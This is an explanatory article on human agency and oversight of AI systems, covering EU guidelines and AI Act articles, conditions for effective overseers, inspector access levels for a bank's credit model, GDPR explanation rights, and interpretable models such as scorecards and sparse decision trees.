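# Human agency and oversight of AI systems: how people inspect a system and step in

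## What human agency and oversight require

People demand that artificial intelligence (AI) systems allow for human agency and human oversight. Human agency is a person's ability to make their own informed decisions, both about an AI system and with its help, without the system manipulating or displacing them. Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. A doctor who weighs a diagnostic program's suggestion and makes up her own mind is exercising agency. A hospital safety officer who tracks the program's error rate, and can switch it off, is exercising oversight. Both need to inspect the system, because nobody can sensibly question, correct or stop something they know nothing about, and much of the difficulty is in working out what to inspect.

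### What there is to inspect

Ordinary software is fairly simple to inspect. Programmers write its source code as a list of instructions, so if a benefits program wrongly rejects everyone born on 29 February, a competent programmer can find the line responsible.

Developers make a learned model by writing code for a training procedure, which runs through a large collection of examples (the training data) and adjusts a set of numbers (the weights) until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. The finished model's behaviour depends on these weights. The source code shows how the computer adjusts and combines them, but it contains no line for "refuse this applicant". The training data do not fully determine the model's behaviour either, since many different sets of weights can fit the same examples and then treat a new case differently.

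Some learned models, such as a scorecard with a dozen entries, are small enough to read. Large neural networks, the kind behind today's chatbots, are not. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described them as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. Each contains billions of numbers whose workings are not obvious. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) also call the values that a network computes while it handles a particular input opaque to a human reader, so they built a tool to translate them into sentences.

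Researchers have spent years trying to work out in full how AI models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved its main effort from that goal to uses that could help safety work within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Both teams still study the inside of models, but two of the groups best placed to produce a full explanation no longer make it their main aim, so oversight of large models has to work without one for now. Overseers also cannot rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which Lindsey expects to become less informative as models do more of their work internally.

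### The 2019 guidelines

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group that the European Commission set up, list "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. The guidelines are not legally binding. A self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers followed in July 2020, and the EU's later law on AI adopted much of the guidelines' vocabulary.

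To support human agency, the group wanted users to be able to make informed, autonomous decisions about AI systems. Users therefore need enough knowledge and the right tools to understand a system, interact with it and, where possible, challenge it. The group was also concerned about manipulation, especially influence that people don't notice. A shopping assistant that learned to push expensive items on tired users late at night would fail to respect their agency, even if every product description were accurate.

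On oversight, the group distinguished three arrangements:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group itself added that this is often neither possible nor desirable.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person can intervene while developers design the system, and monitors it once it runs. (Many engineers use the term only for the monitoring.)
- **Human-in-command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and economic effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

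Other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensively its makers must test it and the stricter its governance must be. For example, a card-fraud filter blocks payments within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each block, so the bank has to test the filter thoroughly beforehand and keep checking afterwards whom it blocks. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much extra testing makes up for a given loss of oversight.

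People can oversee an AI system well while those it affects have no agency. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a learned model. A credit officer reviews every refusal carefully, has the model's documentation, and can overturn any result. An applicant who is refused gets a two-line letter. She does not know that a model scored her, cannot see that it used an income figure three years out of date, and has nowhere to send a correction. More monitoring by the officer would not give her any agency. She needs a reason for the refusal and a way to appeal it. Some laws give people in her position a right to an explanation, and give certain authorities a right to the documents, data and code. Checking whether she still has a real choice also takes different measurements from counting the errors the officer catches.

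In practice the two support each other, since the applicant with the wrong income figure is the person most likely to spot it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection inside the EU's own institutions, includes appeal routes for affected people among the controls in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), and asks organisations to feed what they learn back into the system.

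### Which material for which inspector

*Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) considers which existing software engineering tools apply to each of the Commission's seven requirements. For oversight, someone must inspect how the AI system makes decisions, either through an interpretable model, whose full calculation a person can read and follow, or through design documents, source code or data, depending on the inspector's expertise.

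This claim is useful but untested, since the paper is a short position paper in which no inspector tries out any of these materials. The "or" is also misleading, because the materials do not substitute for one another. An excellent programmer could read every line of a bank's training code and still not know why the model turned down one applicant. A regulator might learn from design documents, but not from the weights, that the bank never meant the model for self-employed people. Which material a person needs also depends on more than expertise. Even an applicant with a doctorate in statistics wants to know about her own refusal before she wants the training set.

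Ahuja and colleagues also argue that software tests can help people understand a system they cannot read. One technique they describe, metamorphic testing, suits cases where nobody knows the exact right output. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then checks whether that effect occurs. For example, if a program ranks CVs, adding relevant keywords to a CV should improve its rank. If the CV drops instead, the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct ranking or inspecting the model's internals.

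### What an overseer needs

Good material is useless to someone who cannot act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), written by a team from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, starts from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. It concludes that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Taking away one condition at a time shows why the paper includes all four, and the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) collects a number of real examples.

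**Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer using a tool that recommends university applicants may only need to be able to ignore it. An overseer whose stop button doesn't work has no causal power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, standardised school grades with an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm.

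People may also be afraid to use an override that works. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a profiling algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above. This is presumably why the EDPS wants operators to have authority to halt an entire system without risk of reprisal.

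**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what the overseer can do about it and what effect that would have. It doesn't require perfect knowledge. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had flight controls, but Boeing had given pilots too little information and training to deal in an emergency with MCAS, an automatic system that unexpectedly pushed the nose down. In the Basque Country, judges received a risk score for partner violence but often had too little training to interpret it.

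**Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and so does boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her distraction, but also faulted Uber for a design that did too little to keep her attentive. The case is a slightly awkward example because putting on a television show is a choice, so it could be classed as bad intentions instead. The same doubt applies to what psychologists call learned carelessness, in which people stop checking after months of faultless automation.

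**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects. At the extreme, a racist in charge of an admissions system could use the override to push down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly. A more ordinary failure occurred in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees passed the notices through without a proper review. The EDPS also describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that correction. The professionals were no more likely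 to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Neither MCAS nor Robodebt used a learned model. Overseers fail for reasons much older than AI, and a more readable model would have done little to help the Polish advisers or the Robodebt staff.

When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", meaning an operator's freedom to override the system. This is narrower than what Sterz and colleagues meant by self-control, and it also differs from the loan applicant's agency.

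Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each condition is enough, because they think it depends on the setting, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, but it means that two people could apply the conditions to the same control room and disagree. A deeper objection comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. She thought this job was impossible as set, because the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. How strongly her objection applies depends on what else the overseer knows. A caseworker who has met the claimant and seen her payslips has evidence that the model lacks, and may catch a mistake that the model would miss, even if the model calculates far better. The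 objection applies to an overseer who sees only the model's inputs and score, because they have no such extra evidence.

The EDPS rejects the common use of human oversight to make up for a badly designed system. It holds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, its design is at fault and nobody should put it into service until its makers have fixed it.

### Oversight in layers

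The overseer in these examples is mostly one person at one screen, but oversight can involve several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an overseer who reads every output but prevents no harm has not been effective.

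The same paper divides the work into at least three layers and illustrates them with radiology. One example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to find bleeding in head scans.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist sees that the tool has missed a bleed and corrects the report for that patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns. A developer or safety officer notices over many scans that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and has it retrained or changes how staff use it.
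- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts. A compliance officer, working from patient reports, orders the retraining.

One person may fill several of these roles. The radiologist is a user of the tool, a real-time overseer when she overrides it, and a source of information for the systemic layer when she reports that its misses are accumulating.

The division matters because some faults can't be seen from one of these positions. If a lender's model turns down women slightly more often than equally reliable men, no single refusal will look wrong, and only someone with the aggregate figures can see the pattern. But that person can't help a patient during an operation. Gaube and colleagues break the work down further. Monitors must have the right information, notice it and read it correctly. Somebody must then be able to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible in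 the circumstances. They also provide a template for recording who does what.

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps with software tools to reach a goal set by a user. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several agents interact, and suggest that makers may need to build limits into such systems before deployment. This is an extreme case of the 2019 rule. If an organisation keeps a nominal overseer anyway, it may wrongly believe it has control, and the overseer may be blamed when it turns out that it did not.

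### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of this. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has a high-risk category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and education. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must also build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

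Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies. For the head-scan tool, this might mean knowing that its makers tested it only on adults, and noticing when the number of alarms doubles after the hospital buys a new scanner.

Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a study cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Awareness looks like a weak remedy, though, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues find the point out of place because it singles out one psychological effect and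 omits others, such as exhaustion.

Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly. If the tool gives a scan a score of 0.8, the radiologist needs to know whether 80 in 100 such scans show a bleed or the number only ranks scans by urgency. Sterz and colleagues observe that the paragraph does not mention the system's input, which may matter just as much. The loan applicant's stale income figure is an example of a problem with the input.

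Point (d) covers the ability to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Polish advisers had this ability on paper. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the advisers' managers would have had to take that requirement into account.

Point (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. Pausing an exam-marking tool delays some results, but a vehicle that stops in the fast lane is not in a safe state. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance how it should stop.

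Points (a) and (c) serve epistemic access, points (d) and (e) serve causal power and self-control, and point (b) falls between epistemic access and self-control. The fourth condition, fitting intentions, has almost no counterpart in the five points, because the law regulates conduct and affects motives only through the threat of penalties. A welfare agency could therefore buy a system that satisfies all five points and still use it to pursue Robodebt's targets. Article 14 also does not define "effectively", so the courts will eventually have to decide what it means.

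The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if the double check is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered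 by the EU product laws in Annex I.

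## Deciding who inspects and what each must find out

An organisation can work out who should get which material in four steps, before it commissions any explanations or opens any code:

1. List everyone who has to inspect the system, including people outside the organisation.
2. Write down the question that each of them must answer.
3. Name the material that answers it.
4. Check that each inspector can read that material and act on what they find.

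Starting with the documents and charts that already exist, and only then looking for people to send them to, can give people information they don't need. A bank that works this way may send accuracy statistics to people who only want to know why it turned them down.

Each inspector's question needs exact wording. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended, the tool had wrongly marked a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk. The developer replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race. Both sides used the same data but took "Is COMPAS fair?" to mean different things.

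A bank has to make the same choice. It can check whether its model turns down a larger share of reliable women than of reliable men, or whether women and men with the same score default equally often. Counting the reliable people it turned down is harder, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### A lender's model, inspector by inspector

The bank in the earlier loan example (the deployer) bought its model from a software company (the provider), which trained it on records of past loans. The model uses 20 facts about each applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, to produce a score from 0 to 1,000. The bank refuses anyone below 600, but a loan officer looks at every refusal and may overturn it. One applicant scored 570. The bank lists her income as €31,000, which was right three years ago, but she now earns €42,000.

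| Inspector | Question | Material | Skill needed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and did it have my details right? | The data it used about her, the main reasons, and what would have changed the result | Ordinary reading | Correct the data, contest the refusal, complain to an authority |
| Loan officer | Should I follow the score for this person? | The model's inputs beside the applicant's own papers, the meaning of the score, known weak spots | Lending experience and training on the tool | Overturn one refusal |
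| Credit-risk expert | Does the model weigh the facts sensibly, and do its scores match actual defaults? | The model itself if people can read it, otherwise explanations of it; repayment records by score | Statistics of lending | Recommend a new cut-off, retraining or withdrawal |
| Compliance officer | Does the bank use the model lawfully, and whom does it refuse? | Instructions, logs, complaints, refusals by group | Law and basic statistics | Suspend the model, alert the provider and the authority |
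| Developer | What causes a fault, and how can we fix it? | Source code, training data, weights, examples of failure | Programming and machine learning | Change and retrain the model |
| Outside auditor | Are the provider's and the bank's claims true? | Test access, design record, interviews with staff | Auditing and machine learning | Report findings |
| Authority | Does the system comply with the law? | Documents and data, then source code if necessary | Law, with technical staff | Order corrections or withdrawal |

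One way to check such a table is to take a known fault and ask who could find it. The applicant would spot the old income figure of €31,000 at once if her letter stated it, and the loan officer would spot it if a recent payslip appeared beside the model's inputs. The developer could study the code at length without finding the error, because the model processed the figure as intended.

Suppose the training records contained hardly any self-employed people. An applicant could not discover this from her own refusal. A loan officer might grow suspicious after dozens of odd scores, and a developer or auditor with the training data could find the gap by counting the records. If the bank can think of a serious fault that nobody in the table would catch, it lacks either an inspector or some material that an inspector needs.

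The bank should also check the last column. An auditor's report changes nothing unless somebody has to respond to it, so the bank should name that person in advance. The loan officer's power to overturn decisions may also exist in the rules but not in practice, as it did for some of the Polish employment advisers.

When an inspector cannot read the material, the organisation can rewrite it, train the inspector or find someone else to read it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should examine confidential material at the companies that build the most capable AI models, then publish their conclusions. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. At a bank, an audit would solve only part of the problem, because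 the applicant can rely on the auditor's finding that the model treats women and men alike, but the auditor won't have checked her income figure.

### Kinds of access

Inspectors also differ in how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, an inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. For example, an auditor could invent a hundred applicants, change only their postcodes, and compare the scores. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as how many points each fact added to or subtracted from a score. White-box access covers all the weights and internal activations, which are the values the model computes while producing an output.

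Outside-the-box access is access to the source code, training data, documents, logs and staff surrounding a model. It is separate from the scale from black-box to white-box access. A compliance officer may have every document but be unable to run the model, while a researcher who downloads a model's weights may know nothing about its training data.

Vadlamani and colleagues list the access that different auditors typically have. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have only black-box access, though they often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. The list has no separate category for documents and data, so a regulator's review of logs counts as access to the model. For the bank, it is clearer to separate access to documents and data from access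 to the model.

The refused applicant has less than black-box access, because she sees one output for one set of inputs and cannot try again with a different income. The loan officer has black-box access if the software lets her rerun an application with corrected figures, and grey-box access if it also lists what each fact contributed. The credit-risk expert needs at least grey-box access. With an interpretable model, she can have white-box access in the most useful sense, because she can read the whole calculation. The developer has every kind of access. The compliance officer relies mostly on outside-the-box access, and the authority starts with it. The outside auditor has whatever access the contract allows, often grey-box access and some documents.

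### Levels that a tester can check

IEEE 7001, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved in 2021, offers a way to set transparency targets for different groups. It covers autonomous systems, including robots and software such as loan-recommendation tools. The standard distinguishes two groups of non-experts (users and the general public) and three groups of experts (certification bodies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings). For each group, it defines levels from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. Each level is testable because it describes something that is either demonstrably present or not.

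The loan officer is a user. For her, the levels would look roughly like this:

1. A manual explains the general principles and gives example scenarios.
2. Interactive training lets her practise on made-up applicants.
3. She can ask for a short, immediate explanation of the latest score.
4. She can ask what the model would do in a situation she describes, such as a higher income.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to what she needs.

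The bank can choose a different level for each group and write those levels into its contract with the provider. But testing that the explanation button works does not show that loan officers understand the explanation. The refused applicant also does not fit neatly into any of the scheme's groups, because she does not use the system and her questions are much more specific than those of the general public, the nearest group.

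### What EU law gives the bank

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the metric used to measure that accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups, the input data the system expects, and how to interpret its output. The loan officer might find it useful to read that about 12 in 100 borrowers with a score of 570 default, and that the provider tested the model on very few self-employed people.

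Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must follow these instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. For banks, complying with the existing financial rules on internal governance counts as monitoring.

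Article 26 also requires the bank to ensure that any input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative". That wording suits a whole dataset better than one applicant's out-of-date income. Her remedy for the wrong figure comes from data protection law.

### What EU law gives the applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers automated decisions about people. When an organisation makes a decision solely by automated means and it significantly affects a person, Article 22 lets her ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to see the data the organisation holds about her and, for automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

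A dispute over a phone contract tested what that phrase means. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency then failed to explain the assessment properly. A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. His list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could verify this information, he also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

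The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a woman had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

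For the loan applicant, such an explanation could read, "With an income of €36,000, you would have passed." She earns €42,000, so she would know immediately that something was wrong. If the bank instead wrote that she needed another €5,000, she would not see the mistake. So she should also ask for the data, which another part of Article 15 allows.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that objects must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In effect, the authority or court receives the formula and can get help reading it, and the person receives an explanation in plain language.

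The weakness is that she can hardly verify a short explanation. Dun & Bradstreet's information suggested that the phone customer had very good credit, while the actual profile rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. The EU Court of Justice answered that the agency had to explain how it reached the actual result, but most people who receive a plausible but wrong explanation will never learn that there is anything to dispute. The bank should therefore also ask its compliance officer to check whether its letters match what the model did.

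The GDPR right is less certain for an applicant when a loan officer really weighs each case. If the officer approves every refusal without weighing it, the decision is effectively automated. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the same court treated the score itself as an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it.

The AI Act partly fills this gap. The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, so it applies even when a decision is not fully automated. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, so a bank cannot avoid high-risk status by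 adding a reviewer.

The research programme AlgoSoc has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical impact, because the GDPR already gives people a similar right and the article applies only to high-risk systems. That seems right for the phone customer, but less so for an applicant whose refusal a person has reviewed. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a test the article itself does not set.

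She may have to wait for it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems like the bank's as high-risk were also postponed to December 2027. Article 86 isn't in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that classification, so she probably can't rely on it much before then. Articles 13 and 26 are in the chapter and start to apply in December 2027.

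### What EU law gives the authority

For a bank's lending model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives it full access to the provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as these are relevant and necessary to its task. It can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request. It must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

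This order suits a learned model fairly well, since an inspector can often learn more from its training data than from its code. A supervisor who wants to know about self-employed borrowers should count them in the data before reading the training program. Oddly, neither of these paragraphs mentions the weights, on which the model's behaviour depends. The authority keeps its broader powers under EU product law and may have to use them. None of these articles gives private auditors access, so they depend on what the bank and the provider agree to.

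### Experts misread things too

An inspector with the right training may still misread the material. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this on data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their daily work, then planted examples of these problems in a 1994 US census dataset that a model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

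Eleven other data scientists each received the dataset, a trained model, a printed tutorial and a tool for inspecting the model. Six worked with a generalised additive model, an interpretable model for which a chart can show each input's separate contribution. Five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs.

For 10% of the high earners, the researchers had replaced age with 38, the average, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the eleven identified the problem. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, which makes each look less important than it is. Three objected to the arbitrary bands for working hours. Only one realised that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category.

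They did better in other parts of the study. Eight found possible improvements by studying 20 people whom the model had misclassified, and ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today. However, the researchers had asked about that directly, and the question could be answered without a chart.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Despite the tutorials, few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. They leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers had made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced participants leaned this way less. The study shows that a data scientist with a standard tool can miss an obvious spike, but not how many faults the observed group would have found without a tool, because everyone in it had one. A provider that fills in missing incomes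 with the average could create such a spike in the bank's model, and the credit-risk expert might invent a reason for it.

Knowledge of AI can even make a reader too trusting. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) showed people with and without an AI background three robots fetching food for stranded space explorers, past rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in words, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed the numbers that determined its choices, which rated how useful each possible action was without indicating why.

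Participants rated the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how easy they were to understand. Both groups trusted the numbers more than was warranted, though for different reasons, and the group with an AI background was more likely to do so. Lahaye (2024), in *Explainable AI*, quotes a participant without AI training who could not understand the numbers and therefore "deemed it to be intelligent". One with AI training did not understand the method either, but found the sight of mathematical calculations reassuring. The experiment measured impressions of imaginary robots, so it cannot show how often a loan officer would make a wrong decision, but it is a reason to be careful about displaying "default probability 0.1273" on her screen.

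Expertise in a subject differs from expertise in AI. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, found in reviews of earlier research that professionals such as doctors and social workers often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task. She also describes a growing gap between newcomers who understand AI but lack experience in the field and veterans who have that experience but don't understand AI. A bank could easily employ both kinds of credit-risk expert and give them the same charts, even though they may need different ones.

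In 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues wrote that there were still no good benchmarks for auditing how people understand, trust and respond to a model's recommendations. Until there are, the bank can run its own small trial by planting a fault in a copy of the model, giving the credit-risk expert the material she would normally receive, and seeing whether she finds the fault. If she doesn't, she needs different material or more training, whatever her qualifications.

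## Choosing a model people can read

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by choosing an interpretable model. Pfau and Jung (2024), in *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, recommend simple models, such as shallow decision trees and linear models with few inputs, to support human agency and oversight. They concede that it is hard to say precisely when a model is simple. Much depends on who has to read it and what that person needs to check.

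### Points-based scorecards

A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Suppose the bank replaced its 20-input model with this sheet:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value for everyone | −4 |
| Recent arrears (a missed payment in the past year) | +2 |
| Low income (below €36,000) | +1 |
| Under a year in the current job | +1 |

As a formula, s = −4 + 2 (recent arrears) + 1 (low income) + 1 (under a year in the job), where each bracket is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. The risk of default is 1/(1+e^−s), where e is about 2.718. Only five totals are possible:

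| Score s | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A high score is now bad, unlike on the bank's old scale. Each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7.

An applicant has recent arrears, a new job and a good income. Her score is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, so her risk is 0.27. Without the arrears, her score would be −3 and her risk 0.05. If the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.10, it refuses her because of the arrears.

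The applicant can check all three facts, redo the addition and see which fact led the bank to refuse her. If she paid on time and the bank misfiled the payment, she knows which record to dispute. The sheet would also help the woman whose income the bank lists as €31,000. If she has just changed jobs, she scores −2, which means a risk of 0.12, and the bank refuses her. With her real income of €42,000, she scores −3 and gets the loan. Neither woman can tell from the sheet whether arrears should count for two points.

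The loan officer can see that the sheet has no line for savings, a guarantor or the reason for a missed payment. If the applicant missed her payment during a week in hospital, the officer knows that the score of −1 doesn't reflect that.

The auditor can recalculate every past decision from the logged facts, and any mismatch means the software doesn't follow the sheet. With repayment records, she can also check whether about 5 in 100 borrowers who scored −3 really defaulted. She will have little repayment data for a score of −1, because the bank lent to hardly anyone with that score. She may ask whom the job rule affects most, since it could count against recent graduates and parents returning to work. She needs the training data to find out where the points came from.

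People wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) traces them to a 1928 model of parole violations. Anyone could read that model, but it was still prejudiced, because it gave men points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

To fit a scorecard from data, a program such as RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimise this sum:

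average loss + λ × (number of facts that receive points)

The loss is log(1+e^s) for a borrower who repaid and log(1+e^−s) for one who defaulted. A score of −3 therefore has a loss of 0.05 if the borrower repays and 3.05 if she defaults. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much an additional fact must improve the predictions to be included on the sheet. Restricting points to whole numbers makes the search hard, because 20 candidate facts allow more than 10^26 combinations of points. RiskSLIM rules out most of these without trying them, and for a moderate number of facts it finds the best or nearly the best sheet within minutes. Developers can also fit an ordinary regression and round its weights, but Rudin warns that this tends to give less accurate models.

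### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The reader starts at the top and follows the answers to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves. The bank could use a tree with three: lend to applicants without recent arrears, lend to applicants with recent arrears who have been in their job for at least a year, and refuse the rest. In this tree, time in a job matters only for applicants with recent arrears, a kind of dependence that the scorecard cannot represent.

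Older methods for fitting decision trees, such as CART from 1984, choose one question at a time, taking whichever best separates the training examples, and later prune branches that contribute little. They never change the first question after choosing later ones. According to Rudin, the resulting model might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer methods optimise the whole tree, minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of leaves. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point.

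One of these methods, CORELS, produces a rule list, which is a tree with a single long branch. Using data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find a list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of both kinds of error were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A judge can read the list in seconds and can object that it treats young men differently from young women.

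Some uses limit how large a model can be. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* considered only rules with fewer than ten steps, so that doctors could work through them while treating an injured child.

### Generalised additive models

On the scorecard, an income of €35,999 costs a point and an income of €36,000 costs nothing. A generalised additive model (GAM) avoids such jumps by replacing the fixed points with one curve per input:

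g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

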